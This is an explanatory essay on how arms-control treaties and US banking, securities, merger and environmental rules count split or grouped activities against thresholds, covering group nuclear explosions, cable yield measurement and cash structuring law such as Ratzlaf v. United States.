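A limit on a group's total yield can protect the limit on each explosion. Assume, for illustration, that the other country can determine the total to within 10 per cent. A group of 1,500 kt could then hide an undeclared explosion of up to 150 kt, the treaty's limit for a single explosion. A group of 3,000 kt, the size Soviet engineers had once planned for the canal, could hide one of 300 kt. The real uncertainty may have been higher or lower, and the 1,500 kt figure was negotiated, so the match with the 150 kt limit in this example is a coincidence.

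On this account, splitting the explosions into two groups of six is much less of a loophole. Each group can hide only 90 kt at the same level of uncertainty, because the other country judges each signal separately. That holds only if the two signals are separate. At a distant station they would overlap, because the shaking from a large explosion lasts longer than the gap of just over five seconds between the groups. Measurement at the site would have to make up for the overlap.

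The split defeats the limit if the limit was meant to restrict the total scale of nuclear excavation. Nothing in the treaty suggests that it was, since the treaty doesn't limit the number of groups.

### Soviet explosions a few minutes apart

The Soviet Union often set off several peaceful explosions within half an hour. Nordyke's history contains eight such series:

| Project and year | Explosions | Interval | Yield of each | Total |
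|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vega 1981 | 2 | 4 minutes | 8.5 kt | 17 kt |
| Vega 1982 | 4 | 5 minutes | 8.5 kt (three), 13.5 kt (one) | 39 kt |
| Lira 1983 | 3 | 5 minutes | 13.5 kt | 40.5 kt |
| Vega 1983 | 6 | 5 minutes | 8.5 kt | 51 kt |
| Lira 1984 | 3 | 5 minutes | 13.5 kt | 40.5 kt |
| Helium 1984 | 2 | 5 minutes | 3.2 kt | 6.4 kt |
| Vega 1984 | 2 | 5 minutes | 3.2 kt | 6.4 kt |
| Helium 1987 | 2 | 5 minutes | 3.2 kt | 6.4 kt |

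The Vega and Lira explosions made underground cavities in salt, mainly to store gas condensate, a liquid that comes up with natural gas. The Helium explosions were meant to increase the flow of oil. All six explosions in the 1983 Vega series were less than 5 km apart, well within the treaty's distance condition, so only the five-minute intervals between them kept them from counting as a group.

Nordyke gives practical reasons for the intervals at Vega. Astrakhan, a city of more than half a million people, was about 40 km away, and the risk of damage to buildings limited the size of any one explosion. Several small explosions could create the same storage volume as a large one with less risk. Firing them minutes apart, rather than on separate days, kept the disruption short and reduced how often people had to leave their homes.

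The intervals would have made a legal difference under the 1990 protocol, which applies its verification thresholds to the planned aggregate yield of a group. As a group, the six Vega explosions of 1983 would have totalled 51 kt, just enough to give the other country the right to measure each of them on site. The three series of about 40 kt would have exceeded the 35 kt threshold for advance notice and inspection. Each individual explosion was well below 35 kt.

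The Soviet Union can't have chosen the intervals to avoid these duties, because the protocol didn't yet exist, and under the original terms a group of 51 kt would not have given the other country a right to send observers. But the series show that a state can have a good reason to split up its explosions, and that a rule based only on time treats such a state the same as one trying to avoid inspection.

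Splitting up the explosions was easy here because each cavity was a separate job. It would have been harder for a canal, where the charges have to work together. The time window is therefore hardest to evade when the engineering requires nearly simultaneous explosions.

### Counting tests and counting devices

Between the early 1960s and the mid-1990s, six countries conducted more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests, according to Richards and Zavales. Most were single explosions, but more than a hundred consisted of two or more. The number of tests is therefore smaller than the number of explosions, and the number of explosions can in turn be smaller than the number of devices. The two treaties draw these distinctions differently:

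| | Weapon tests | Peaceful explosions |
|---|---|---|
| A device | Nuclear explosive | Explosive |
| A single release of energy | "Explosion": the release from one canister, which may hold several devices | "Individual explosion": the release from one explosive |
| Several releases together | "Test": all within 2 km and 0.1 second | "Group explosion": linked by gaps of up to 40 km and five seconds |
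| Limit on the sum | 150 kt | 1,500 kt, with no more than 150 kt for each |

Under the 1990 protocol, two devices in one canister count as one explosion, and several canisters inside the window count as one test. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* also obliges each country to keep the number of its tests to a minimum, and a country can reduce that number by firing more devices at once, as long as their combined yield stays within 150 kt.

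Some verification rights also depend on the count. In each of the first five years after the treaty entered into force, a country that conducted fewer than two tests above 50 kt had to let the other country measure two of its largest tests, even those of 50 kt or less. Suppose a country plans two explosions of 60 kt and several small tests in one of those years. If it fires the two large ones separately, they count as two tests above 50 kt, and the extra right doesn't arise. If it fires them together inside the window, they count as one test of 120 kt, and the other country may also measure one of the small tests.

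Lists of peaceful explosions raise the same problem. Nordyke lists the 1973 American project Rio Blanco as one explosion of 99 kt, although it used three 33 kt devices about 130 metres apart in a single hole. He counts 122 explosions in the Soviet programme but about 128 devices. Four entries account for the difference. Tel'kem-2 and Taiga used three devices each, and a 1965 oil project and a 1984 mining experiment used two each. If the 1979 Azgir explosion was a pair, the number of devices rises to 129.

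The eight series in the table above contribute 24 explosions to the Soviet total of 122, because Nordyke lists each explosion separately. With a ten-minute window, he would have counted each series as one group, and the total would have been 106 for the same devices.

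## Measuring each explosion inside a group

The treaty requires that the other country be able to identify and measure each explosion only when a group's total yield exceeds 150 kt. A smaller total needs no such check because even if one charge released all the energy of a 140 kt group, that charge would be lawful. Above 150 kt, the total is no longer enough to establish that every explosion is within the limit, and distant seismometers can't measure the individual yields.

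The other country therefore has to measure at the site. The State Department told NATO allies that the Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its own territory. President Ford called the treaty a "historic milestone" for much the same reason, according to the department's *Editorial Note* on the signing ceremony.

### Reading a yield from a crushed cable

Hydrodynamic measurement, the method both countries accepted, relies on the shock wave close to the explosive. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) explains that the explosion turns the charge and the nearest rock into a bubble of hot gas, which expands and drives a shock wave outward. The pressure is so high at first that the rock behaves like a fluid, which gives the method its name. At a given distance, a larger explosion produces a faster shock wave. Farther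 out, the wave weakens into ordinary seismic waves, which typically carry less than 5 per cent of the energy.

Technicians measure the speed of the shock wave with a cable placed in the hole with the explosive. An instrument on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable. Each pulse reflects from the far end, and the time it takes to return gives the cable's length. After the explosion, the shock wave crushes the cable from the far end towards the surface, so each pulse returns sooner than the last. The shrinking length gives the shock front's position at each moment, and therefore its speed. Analysts then work out which yield would produce that motion in the surrounding rock.

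The negotiators of 1976 had in mind a cable system called SLIFER. *Use of CORRTEX to Measure Explosive Performance and Stem Behavior* (Schmitt and Dick, 1985) describes a later system, CORRTEX, which the Los Alamos weapons laboratory developed as a possible way to verify this treaty. CORRTEX took 4,000 readings, one every 10 to 90 millionths of a second, and could resolve changes of 3 cm in the length of a cable several kilometres long. The cable had to be straight, because if it sagged, the shock wave destroyed a length of cable greater than the distance it had travelled, and the wave's speed appeared too high.

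Lamb gives a simplified model of the shock wave:

speed of the front ≈ A × [1 + (r₀ / r)^1.5]

Here r is the distance from the explosion, and A is the speed that the front approaches as it weakens. The distance r₀ marks the change from a strong shock to a weak one and grows with the cube root of the yield. For granite, A is 2.8 km per second, and r₀ is about 20 metres for a 150 kt explosion. At 16 metres, the model gives a speed of 6.7 km per second for 150 kt and 8.4 for 300 kt. At 50 metres the speeds are 3.5 and 3.8, so the difference used to estimate the yield is much smaller. The properties of the rock also matter less close to the explosion.

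The Soviets nevertheless wanted the cable to end as far from the explosive as possible. Scowcroft explained that the cable would also pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which can reveal details of the device's design. He found the Soviet position curious because moving the cable away made the yield measurement less accurate, and the cable would still pick up the pulse.

The original *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, which the two countries signed with the treaty in 1976, set the distance by formula. For charges of 20 kt or more, the distance in metres from the bottom of the explosive's canister to the end of the cable had to be three times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, which is 16 metres for a 150 kt charge. A similar formula gives 7.5 metres for a 10 kt charge, so the cable would end alongside a canister of the standard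 10 metre length. The 1990 protocol replaced the formula with a fixed gap of three metres between cable and canister.

Other rules made the ground around the explosive more like the uniform rock that the calculations assume. The country carrying out the explosion had to fill the hole with material at least 70 per cent as dense as the surrounding rock, and it needed the other country's consent to use a canister longer than 10 metres. The other country could check the rock samples and watch the explosive go into the hole.

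Each country also had to trust equipment that the other had handled. Under both protocols, the visiting country delivers two identical sets of equipment in sealed containers, and the host chooses one for the measurement. The host may keep the other set for inspection for up to 30 days after the explosion. A visitor who hid a spying device in one set would risk the host finding it, and the host has little chance to tamper with the set in use.

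### Measuring several explosions at once

In a group, the shock wave from one charge can destroy the cable beside another before that cable has recorded anything. The 1976 protocol dealt with this through rules on spacing and timing for groups above 150 kt. A 150 kt charge had to be at least 53 metres from any other charge's cable. If the charges were in separate holes, the longest permitted interval between explosions was:

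interval in milliseconds = (distance in metres − 10 × cube root of the larger yield in kt) / 6

In effect, the second charge had to go off at least about 9 milliseconds before a shock front moving at 6 km per second could reach its cable, to leave time for the reading. For 150 kt canal charges 244 metres apart, the longest interval was about 32 milliseconds. Only charges at least 30 km apart could be fired five seconds apart, the longest interval the treaty allows within a group. The charges in a large group therefore had to be either fired almost simultaneously or placed far apart.

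Charges that shared a hole had to explode in order, starting with the one farthest from the entrance. That charge's cable ran past the others on the way to the surface, so an earlier explosion nearer the entrance would have cut it.

The 1990 protocol has no such formulas. It requires the state carrying out the explosions to choose their positions, order and intervals so that none interferes with the measurement of another. If the engineering makes this impossible, the two countries must agree on a different method, but this option isn't available for groups above 150 kt.

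### Counting the explosions

A cable measures only the explosive beside it, so it can't reveal one that the host has not declared. The local seismic network, a temporary set of seismometers around the site, was meant to reveal undeclared explosives. Under the 1990 protocol, the network's task is to identify the number of individual explosions in a group. The visiting country may install up to eight more stations than there are explosives, all within 15 km of the points above the explosives. The 1976 limit was five more, so the maximum for a group of ten explosives rose from 15 stations to 18.

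According to Scowcroft, the network might pick up the first signal from an undeclared explosion some distance from the project. If the undeclared explosion was directly beneath the seismometers, they could detect only the later collapse of the cavity it left and couldn't estimate the explosion's yield. He found the network's contribution very difficult to quantify and thought it might work mainly as a deterrent.

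### Declarations and rising duties

The duties increased with the planned total yield. The table sets out the main ones under each protocol.

| Planned total yield | 1976 protocol | 1990 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Purpose, place, date, total yield and type of rock, at least 90 days before placing the charges | Firing times, at least two days before |
| Above 35 kt | Nothing further | 180 days' notice, with the number and yield of the charges; right to inspect the site |
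| Above 50 kt | Number, yield, position and timing of the charges | Right to measure the yield of each explosion |
| Above 75 kt | Detailed geology of the site | Nothing further |
| Above 100 kt | 180 days' notice; maps and facilities; observers if both countries agree | Nothing further |
| Above 150 kt | Right to send observers and measure each explosion | Agreed procedures for identifying and measuring each explosion; right to a local seismic network |
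| Above 500 kt | Right to a local seismic network; no more than five charges of 50 kt or less | Nothing further |

In 1976 the Department of State explained that the steps matched the amount of verification to the possibility of evasion. By 1990 the United States wanted much more measurement. According to Lamb, the Reagan administration had decided that distant seismic readings were not accurate enough to monitor weapon tests, and from 1983 it pressed for routine use of the cable method at those tests. The lower thresholds for peaceful explosions were consistent with that policy.

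Observers could check their measurements against the host's declarations. For a group of more than 50 kt, the host had to state the number of charges, each one's planned yield, depth and position relative to the others, and the intervals between explosions. Under the 1990 protocol, the stated intervals must be accurate to a tenth of a second, and the positions to within 10 per cent of the distance to the nearest charge or 100 metres, whichever is smaller. The host must declare the number of charges and their yields 180 days before it begins placing the charges, and the exact layout 60 days before if the other country has chosen to measure or inspect.

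Suppose a host country has declared ten charges of 14 kt and then decides to add an eleventh. The total rises from 140 to 154 kt, so the two countries must agree on procedures for the group, and the other country gains the right to install a seismic network. The host must report the change immediately. If the other country has already chosen to measure or inspect, the host can't begin placing the charges until 90 days after that report, unless both countries agree on an earlier date. The 1976 protocol counted the 90 days up to the explosion itself, which left less time to prepare.

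The 1990 wording leaves a small gap. A country that has declined to measure or inspect an explosion regains the right only if the host moves the explosion or changes its date by 60 days or more, so adding an explosive charge doesn't restore the right. This hardly matters for a group above 150 kt, because the host still needs agreed procedures. A smaller group can't contain an unlawful explosion unless the host has also lied about the yields.

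Emergencies, such as a gas well on fire, justify shorter notice. The group may then include at most three explosions, with a total yield of at most 100 kt, so a state can't use an emergency to avoid the stricter rules for large groups.

### A hidden explosion of 300 kt

In March 1976, Scowcroft reported one way US officials thought the Soviet Union could cheat. It would announce a group of 20 to 30 charges of about 20 kt each, 400 to 500 kt in all, but each would actually yield less than 5 to 10 kt. That might create enough uncertainty to conceal another explosion of about 300 kt. For example, 25 charges of 5 kt and a hidden one of 300 kt add up to 425 kt, so distant stations would record roughly the announced total.

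The scheme depends on poor cable readings for small charges. If the cables couldn't reliably distinguish 5 kt from 20 kt, the declared yields would appear to account for the whole signal. The weapons laboratories therefore wanted the rule on cable placement changed for charges below 50 kt.

Scowcroft and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency both considered the scheme implausible. Observers at the site or satellite photographs might reveal the preparations. A test hidden beneath other explosions would give its designers poor data. The Soviets would have to explain why so many proven devices had failed at once, since the treaty allowed them to develop such devices only at weapon test sites. They could also test at almost the same yield at a weapon test site, with less risk of detection and much better data.

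Two of these reasons are questionable. The failed devices would need explaining only if the cables showed that they had failed, and the laboratories doubted that the cables would. The comparison with a weapon test site is also weak. Lamb cites a State Department estimate that distant readings of Soviet tests near 150 kt were uncertain by a factor of two. On that basis, a single test of 300 kt had only a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be 150 kt or less. A reading of 250 kt would not have proved a violation, but it would have attracted attention. The poor test data and the risk of discovery at the site are stronger objections, because they don't depend on the accuracy of yield estimates.

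The signed 1976 protocol keeps the earlier formula, so the Soviets don't seem to have accepted the laboratories' cable rule. But the protocol also bars a group above 500 kt from including more than five charges of 50 kt or less. This limit probably replaced the cable rule, since it keeps large groups from consisting mainly of the charges that the cables measured worst.

It would not have prevented the scenario in Scowcroft's memorandum. A group of 400 to 500 kt falls just below the threshold for both the limit on small charges and the right to a seismic network. The original US demand for a network above 300 kt would have covered such a group. The 1990 protocol has no separate limit on small charges, but it covers the group because it sets the network threshold at 150 kt.

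### Measurement error and the permitted total

The same percentage error leaves room for a larger hidden explosion when the permitted total is larger. Lamb reports that the best distant seismic methods might reach an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3 for tests at a well-calibrated site. If the same factor applied to groups, 300 kt could be hidden in a 1,000 kt group and 450 kt in a 1,500 kt group. Peaceful explosions took place in less familiar ground, so the real margin was probably wider.

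Cables at the site reduce the problem only if their errors aren't all in the same direction. Suppose each reading of a 150 kt explosion has a typical error of 15 per cent, or 22.5 kt. With ten explosions and independent errors, high and low readings partly cancel, and the typical error in the sum is about 71 kt. If the same mistake about the rock shifts all ten readings by 22.5 kt in the same direction, the error in the sum is 225 kt. Lamb warns that the cable method, like the seismic one, is subject to both independent and shared errors.

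This connection helps explain why the US negotiators wanted a better cable rule in return for a higher group limit. According to the U.S. State Department's record, their instructions described the existing rule as adequate for 1,000 kt. To raise the limit from 1,000 to 1,500 kt without leaving more room for a hidden explosion, the percentage error would have to fall by a third, for instance from 15 to 10 per cent.

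The treaty thus lets a state release ten times as much energy in a group of explosions if the other country can measure each one. This works because the two countries were worried about a single large explosion, and ten explosions of 150 kt are no substitute for one of 1,500 kt in testing a warhead. If the danger came from the combined energy, measuring each explosion would show how large the total was but would not be a reason to permit it.

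The allowance also depends on confidence that the declaration omits no part, and the 1,500 kt limit restricts the damage if that confidence is misplaced. Better measurement doesn't oblige anyone to raise a limit. The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty introduced on-site measurement of weapon tests but kept the limit on their combined yield at 150 kt.

### A procedure without a test

No group explosion after 1976 was large enough to test these provisions. Even the salvo the Soviets had ready along the canal route would have required declarations but no measurement. The lower thresholds of 1990 came after the Soviet programme had ended.

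Experience with the cables therefore came from other work. Schmitt and Dick tried their instrument on conventional explosives in Colorado oil shale, where it could show whether a charge had detonated properly, and their group also took part in selected US nuclear tests. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes an arrangement for weapon tests with the cable in a separate hole about 50 feet from the explosive. This work doesn't show whether two governments could agree on a layout for ten explosions, measure all of them at once and be confident that there were no others.

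## Rules against splitting in banking, securities, merger and environmental law

No group explosion ever tested the nuclear rules, but people have been trying for decades to evade several ordinary US laws that impose a duty on transactions or projects above a certain size. The obvious way to do so is to split a transaction or project into parts below that size.

Legislators and regulators use four grounds for counting separate activities as one. A rule can add up everything within a fixed period, as the nuclear treaties do with windows of seconds. It can also combine activities because someone split them to avoid a legal duty, because they depend on one another in practice, or because one owner controls them all. These laws impose duties to report, register or obtain a permit, and none sets a cap.

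### Cash deposits in one business day

A US bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Congress passed the law requiring this in 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks. A customer could avoid the report by depositing the same money in smaller amounts. *Aggregation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day.

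All the bank's domestic branches count as one institution. The bank totals money paid in and money taken out separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $6,000 withdrawal on the same day don't lead to a report. A deposit made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday counts as received on the next business day.

Suppose a shop owner has $12,000 in cash and pays it in as three deposits of $4,000. The result depends on where and when she makes them:

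| The three deposits | Report? |
|---|---|
| Monday, all at one branch | Yes, if the bank knows they are all hers |
| Monday, at three branches of one bank | Yes, on the same condition |
| Saturday, Sunday and Monday, at one bank | Yes, on the same condition, because all three count as Monday's |
| Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, at one bank | No |
| Monday, at three unrelated banks | No |

The dates and amounts are easy to prove, and her reasons don't matter, but it is harder to prove what the bank knew. The same-day rule began as an instruction on the report form, which covered transactions that an institution was "aware" of. The Treasury changed that wording when it moved the rule into its regulations in 1987, according to a notice from FINRA, which supervises US brokers. The text for banks now refers to "knowledge" without defining it. The matching rule for casinos, also titled *Aggregation*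 in the Code of Federal Regulations, is stricter because a casino has knowledge if any employee learns of the transactions on the job, including from the casino's records.

A shop that deposits $12,000 of honest takings from a busy Saturday also triggers a report. This does little harm, since a report is not an accusation. People who can wait a day or who have accounts at several banks can avoid being reported.

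A much longer period can work if the rule also requires another link between the payments. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a business that receives cash, such as a car dealer, must add up the payments it receives within 12 months for a single transaction or for related ones. If the shop owner buys a car with three cash payments of $4,000, in January, May and September, the dealer must report within 15 days of the third payment. If a bank added up all of a customer's cash deposits over 12 months, it would have to report nearly every shop that takes cash.

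### Thirty days between securities offerings

A company that offers shares or bonds to investors in the United States must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. The exemptions have conditions, and some forbid general solicitation, which means seeking investors through public advertising. A company might therefore split one offering into several that each qualify for an exemption, even though the whole would not. O'Melveny's *Overview of New Securities Act Rule 152 on Integration* (2021) explains that the doctrine of integration exists to stop this.

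From 1962 the SEC compared offerings on five factors. According to the Securities Law Blog, these included whether the offerings belonged to a single plan of financing and whether they involved the same class of securities. A company could not be sure of the result of this relationship test in advance. The SEC replaced the test with a new Rule 152, in force since 15 March 2021 (Locke Lord, *Integration of Private and Public Offerings 2022*, 2022).

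The rule, titled *Integration* in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a company need not argue that its offerings are separate. Offerings more than 30 calendar days apart count as separate. If one ends on 1 March, a second that begins on 1 April qualifies, but under the rule's wording one that begins on 31 March, exactly 30 days later, does not. The SEC's plain-language guide gives the gap as "30 days or more", which would include 31 March.

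Measuring the gap between two offerings requires knowing when each began and ended. An offering begins with the first offer to an investor and ends when the company and its agents stop trying to sell. The SEC added a list of signs for each date, because the evidence differs between exemptions. A private sale, for example, may end on the day the company has binding commitments for everything it meant to sell.

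Two offerings made within 30 days of each other are not automatically treated as one, because the company can still show that each meets the conditions of its own exemption. Suppose it advertises one offering and, ten days after closing it, begins a private offering that it may not advertise. For each buyer in the private offering, the company must reasonably believe either that it didn't find the buyer through advertising or that it had a substantial relationship with the buyer before the private offering began. This condition applies even if the company waits longer than 30 days. The SEC thus directly restricts the use of advertising to find buyers for a private offering, which was the abuse it feared, and relies on the 30-day window in other cases.

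A company that needs money twice in one month for unrelated reasons falls inside the window, but it only has to prove that its exemptions apply. A company that planned both sales from the start and waits 31 days between them is in a less certain position. The SEC backs its fixed period with a purpose test, which denies the rule's protection to any "plan or scheme to evade" registration, even one that complies with the text.

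### The offence of structuring

Congress did the same for cash. The shop owner's deposits on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday trigger no report, but they may be a crime. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a section of the U.S. Code, bans structuring a transaction with one or more banks to evade the reporting duty. It also bans attempting to do so or helping someone else do so. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offender is also breaking another US law or engaging in a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

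The offence adds the pieces together in a different sense from the one-day rule. It punishes the customer for splitting the money but doesn't make the bank go back and file the missing report. The pieces can be any length of time apart and can go to different banks.

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), gives an example of evidence of purpose. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. He learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues in exchange for the customer's money. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks.

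Ratzlaf bought cheques for $9,500 each from different banks. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy two, but cancelled when the bank told them it would have to file a report. He then paid off $76,000 of the debt, the value of eight such cheques. A few weeks later he gave cash to three other people to buy more.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports, but said he hadn't known this was illegal. At that time a separate section punished only people who "willfully" broke the structuring rule, and the Court decided by five votes to four that the government had to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal. Ten of the eleven federal appeals courts that had considered the question had ruled the other way. The Treasury had once proposed that banks warn their customers about the offence but had dropped the idea, so some customers may well not have known about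 it.

Justice Ginsburg's opinion for the majority relied on examples of honest people who might split a transaction. A business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the chance of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or might want to hide money from a former spouse. Other laws also allowed splitting. In 1862 Congress put a duty of two cents on bank cheques of $20 or more, and the Court later held that a man could lawfully pay a $20 debt with two cheques for $10. In 1994 a person could give someone $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day without having to report a taxable gift, because the gift allowance applied to each calendar year separately.

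Justice Blackmun, for the four dissenters, answered that anyone who commits this offence knows that the bank has a duty to report, and so can hardly claim surprise that the law regulates large amounts of cash. He also did not think it plainly innocent to set out to deprive the government of information it was entitled to. His argument fits Ratzlaf's conduct better than the majority's examples do. The burglary case is more difficult, because the depositor wants to keep the information from the government only to keep it from thieves.

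Before the decision, investigators had collected evidence that defendants meant to avoid the reports, but generally none that they knew splitting was a crime. Prosecutors therefore had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted filed large numbers of petitions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for this offence, effective 23 September 1994. Since then the government has had to prove only that the defendant's purpose was to evade the report.

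Under the amendment, the Court's business owner commits the offence because she knows about the reports and splits her cash to avoid them, even though she has nothing criminal to hide. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week because the safe is full doesn't commit it, although the two bank statements would be identical. Prosecutors must distinguish the two cases with evidence from outside the accounts, such as Ratzlaf's cancelled purchases. Someone who has learned the threshold, never mentions it and varies the size of the deposits leaves much less evidence.

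### Mergers that look like several small deals

US merger law has a purpose test with a milder result. Companies planning certain mergers or acquisitions must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice and wait a set period before completing the deal, according to an early FTC explanation of the rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), often called Rule 801.90, the agencies disregard any arrangement that the parties adopted to avoid this duty and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

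The rule's text gives the example of a company that owns 20 hardware stores, each a separate corporation. The company agrees to sell them all to one buyer for more than $50 million, the threshold before periodic adjustments. The parties sign five contracts of $12 million, each for four stores, and complete them on five successive days. No contract reaches the threshold, but the total is $60 million. If the parties split the sale to avoid notification, the contracts count as one deal, and the parties must notify and wait.

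Splitting can also use a sequence of different steps. In the rule's other example, two large companies want to form a joint venture with more than $100 million. One of them creates a subsidiary with assets of $3,000 and sells half of the subsidiary's shares to the other for $1,500. Each then puts more than $50 million into the subsidiary in return for new shares. Every step is exempt on its own, because the sale is small and each company already owns half of the subsidiary when it makes the large contribution. A rule that only added up similar payments over some period would have trouble catching this case. Rule 801.90 instead compares the result with the joint venture that the companies wanted from the start.

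According to Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured*, the main evidence of purpose is whether the parties had reasons for the structure other than avoidance. For example, a buyer might sign five contracts because its bank releases the loan in five instalments. The risk of misjudging purpose is in deals with mixed reasons, such as a staged purchase that suits the bank and also happens to avoid a filing. Lawyers can also supply a business reason for a structure that the parties chose mainly for avoidance.

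In a case against Canon and Toshiba, the FTC stressed that an arrangement can be a breach even if it only postpones the filing. This makes sense for a duty to give advance notice, because a notice that arrives after the buyer has taken control is of little use.

The agencies have struggled to make this test more certain. A company can reduce the price of what a buyer acquires by paying its owners cash just before the sale, in a special dividend. In 2003 FTC staff advised that such a dividend could never be an avoidance device. The FTC later withdrew this advice, which had given every seller with spare cash a lawful way to get under the threshold. The rule itself remains in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reports that two senators invoked it in March 2026.

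### Factory changes that belong together

A relationship test depends on how the pieces are related rather than on the motive for splitting them. Under the US New Source Review programme, a factory or power station must get a permit before starting construction that would substantially increase its air pollution. A major permit can require the best available pollution controls, which gives owners a strong reason to stay below the threshold.

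For a plant that is already a major source, the calculation has two steps. The first is to determine whether the project alone causes a significant increase in emissions. The second applies only if it does, and also counts other increases and decreases at the plant over a five-year period. The result therefore depends on how the project is defined.

Suppose the threshold for some pollutant is 40 tons a year, and a factory installs a furnace that adds 25 tons and a dryer that adds 20. If they count as one project, they add 45 tons, and the calculation goes on to the second step. If they count as two, each is below the threshold, so the calculation stops at the first step and never reaches the five-year total, which might have caught the split.

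The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out its test for whether changes at a plant count as one project in 2009 and confirmed it in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018). A plant must add together the emissions of changes that are "substantially related", which depends mainly on whether they are technically or economically connected. If a plant adds a furnace that can't run without a new dryer, or if the owner would not have paid for one without the other, they are probably one project. Engineering drawings, budgets and planning documents can prove the connection, even without evidence that the owner wanted to avoid a permit.

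Timing is a secondary factor. Work done at the same time isn't presumed to be related, which protects a plant that closes for maintenance every few years and does many unconnected jobs during the same shutdown. The EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are unrelated, since they probably come from different rounds of planning and funding. The gap is measured using the date each change was approved, or the date construction began if the change needs no permit. Evidence to the contrary, such as a company plan to make an improvement in phases, can rebut the presumption.

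In 2006 the EPA proposed to write its principles into the regulations. It gave up because it could not draw a clear line between related and unrelated changes, and in 2009 it issued an interpretation of the existing text instead. That interpretation has a less secure legal footing than a rule. An environmental group challenged it in court, and the case was on hold while the EPA reconsidered. ArentFox Schiff's *EPA Completes Reconsideration of “Project Aggregation” Final Action* noted that the EPA's 2018 decision allowed the case to resume.

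The word "substantially" is meant to keep the test from joining everything at a site. A 1993 EPA memorandum on a 3M research centre in Minnesota had taken a wider view, treating the centre's research projects as connected because they all served the plant's general purpose, even if they were conceived and funded separately. The EPA later worried that, on this reasoning, almost any activity at a plant would be related to any other. An owner who replaced a boiler might then have to count an unconnected laboratory as well.

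The narrower test lets through changes with a real but weak connection. It also lets through a phased plan if the phases are more than three years apart and nobody wrote the plan down.

Owners can also stay below a threshold by combining unrelated projects. Suppose the factory closes an old kiln at the same time, which cuts its emissions by 10 tons a year. If the owner describes the furnace, the dryer and the closure as one project, the increase falls from 45 tons to 35, below the threshold. The EPA recognised in 2018 that owners could group projects artificially, but left the problem for a later rule. An aggregation rule that allows reductions to offset increases must therefore guard against both splitting and grouping.

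### Companies with the same owner

A fourth way to split an activity is to divide it among several companies. Rules usually counter this by adding up the activity of companies under common control. Merger law does so in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coverage Rules*, under headings such as "Acquiring and acquired persons" and "Aggregation of voting securities, assets and non-corporate interests". If one company owns 20 hardware stores, each a separate corporation, the merger rules treat them all as part of a single "person".

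Ownership is generally easier to prove than purpose. Share registers and contracts record it, and the owner's reasons for setting up the companies don't matter. A drafter must choose how large a holding amounts to control, and two owners may both meet that threshold. In another example on the same page as Rule 801.90, companies A and B each take a half share in a partnership, which gives both of them control. A contributes $100 million in cash and a plant worth $250 million, and B contributes $350 million in cash.

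A need not notify the agencies, because it already owned the plant and the cash is exempt, but B must, because it is gaining control of a plant that belonged to someone else. An aggregation rule based on control must therefore specify whose total it is calculating, even when both owners have the same share.

A test of common control can miss a split if control changes partway through, as it does with the hardware stores. Once the first four stores have passed to the buyer, they are no longer part of the seller. The rule that adds a buyer's earlier purchases from the same seller therefore doesn't count them, and the next day's purchase starts again from zero. The agencies need Rule 801.90 for this case because it looks at the purpose behind the five contracts, which stays the same.

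Banks must also decide who counts as one person. The one-day rule for cash adds up transactions "by or on behalf of any person", and a company is legally a person. If the shop owner runs three companies and each deposits $4,000 on Monday, there may be one depositor or three. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, issued guidance on such cases in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012). FinCEN also treats a customer who hands cash to the bank's agent as dealing directly with the bank, so using such a middleman does not break the link between them.

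A rule could require a bank to add together the three companies' deposits whenever the companies share an owner. That is simple, but it combines the deposits of a bakery and a garage that have only an investor in common. The rule could instead add the deposits only if the owner runs the companies as one business. The bank would then need evidence, such as shared staff or one company paying another's bills, and the rule would become a relationship test. Neither version covers unrelated people who cooperate, like the three whom Ratzlaf sent out with cash, unless the bank knows whom they are acting for.

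### Waiting out a window or proving a link

A fixed period is useful because people can apply it before they act. The shop owner can look at a calendar and know whether the bank will report her deposits, but an evader can also work out how long to wait.

How much this matters depends on how the burden of waiting compares with the burden of the duty. A depositor loses almost nothing by holding back $4,000 until Tuesday. A company that needs money to pay its staff may not be able to wait 31 days for its next offering. A factory that delays its dryer for three years loses three years of production, which may well be worth more than the permit costs.

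A longer period makes it harder to avoid a threshold by waiting, but it also catches more innocent activity. A shop that deposits $2,500 in cash five days a week stays well below $10,000 a day. If banks added up deposits by the week, the total would be $12,500, and the shop's bank would file 52 reports a year about ordinary trade. The EPA's three-year period avoids this because changes must also be substantially related to be counted together.

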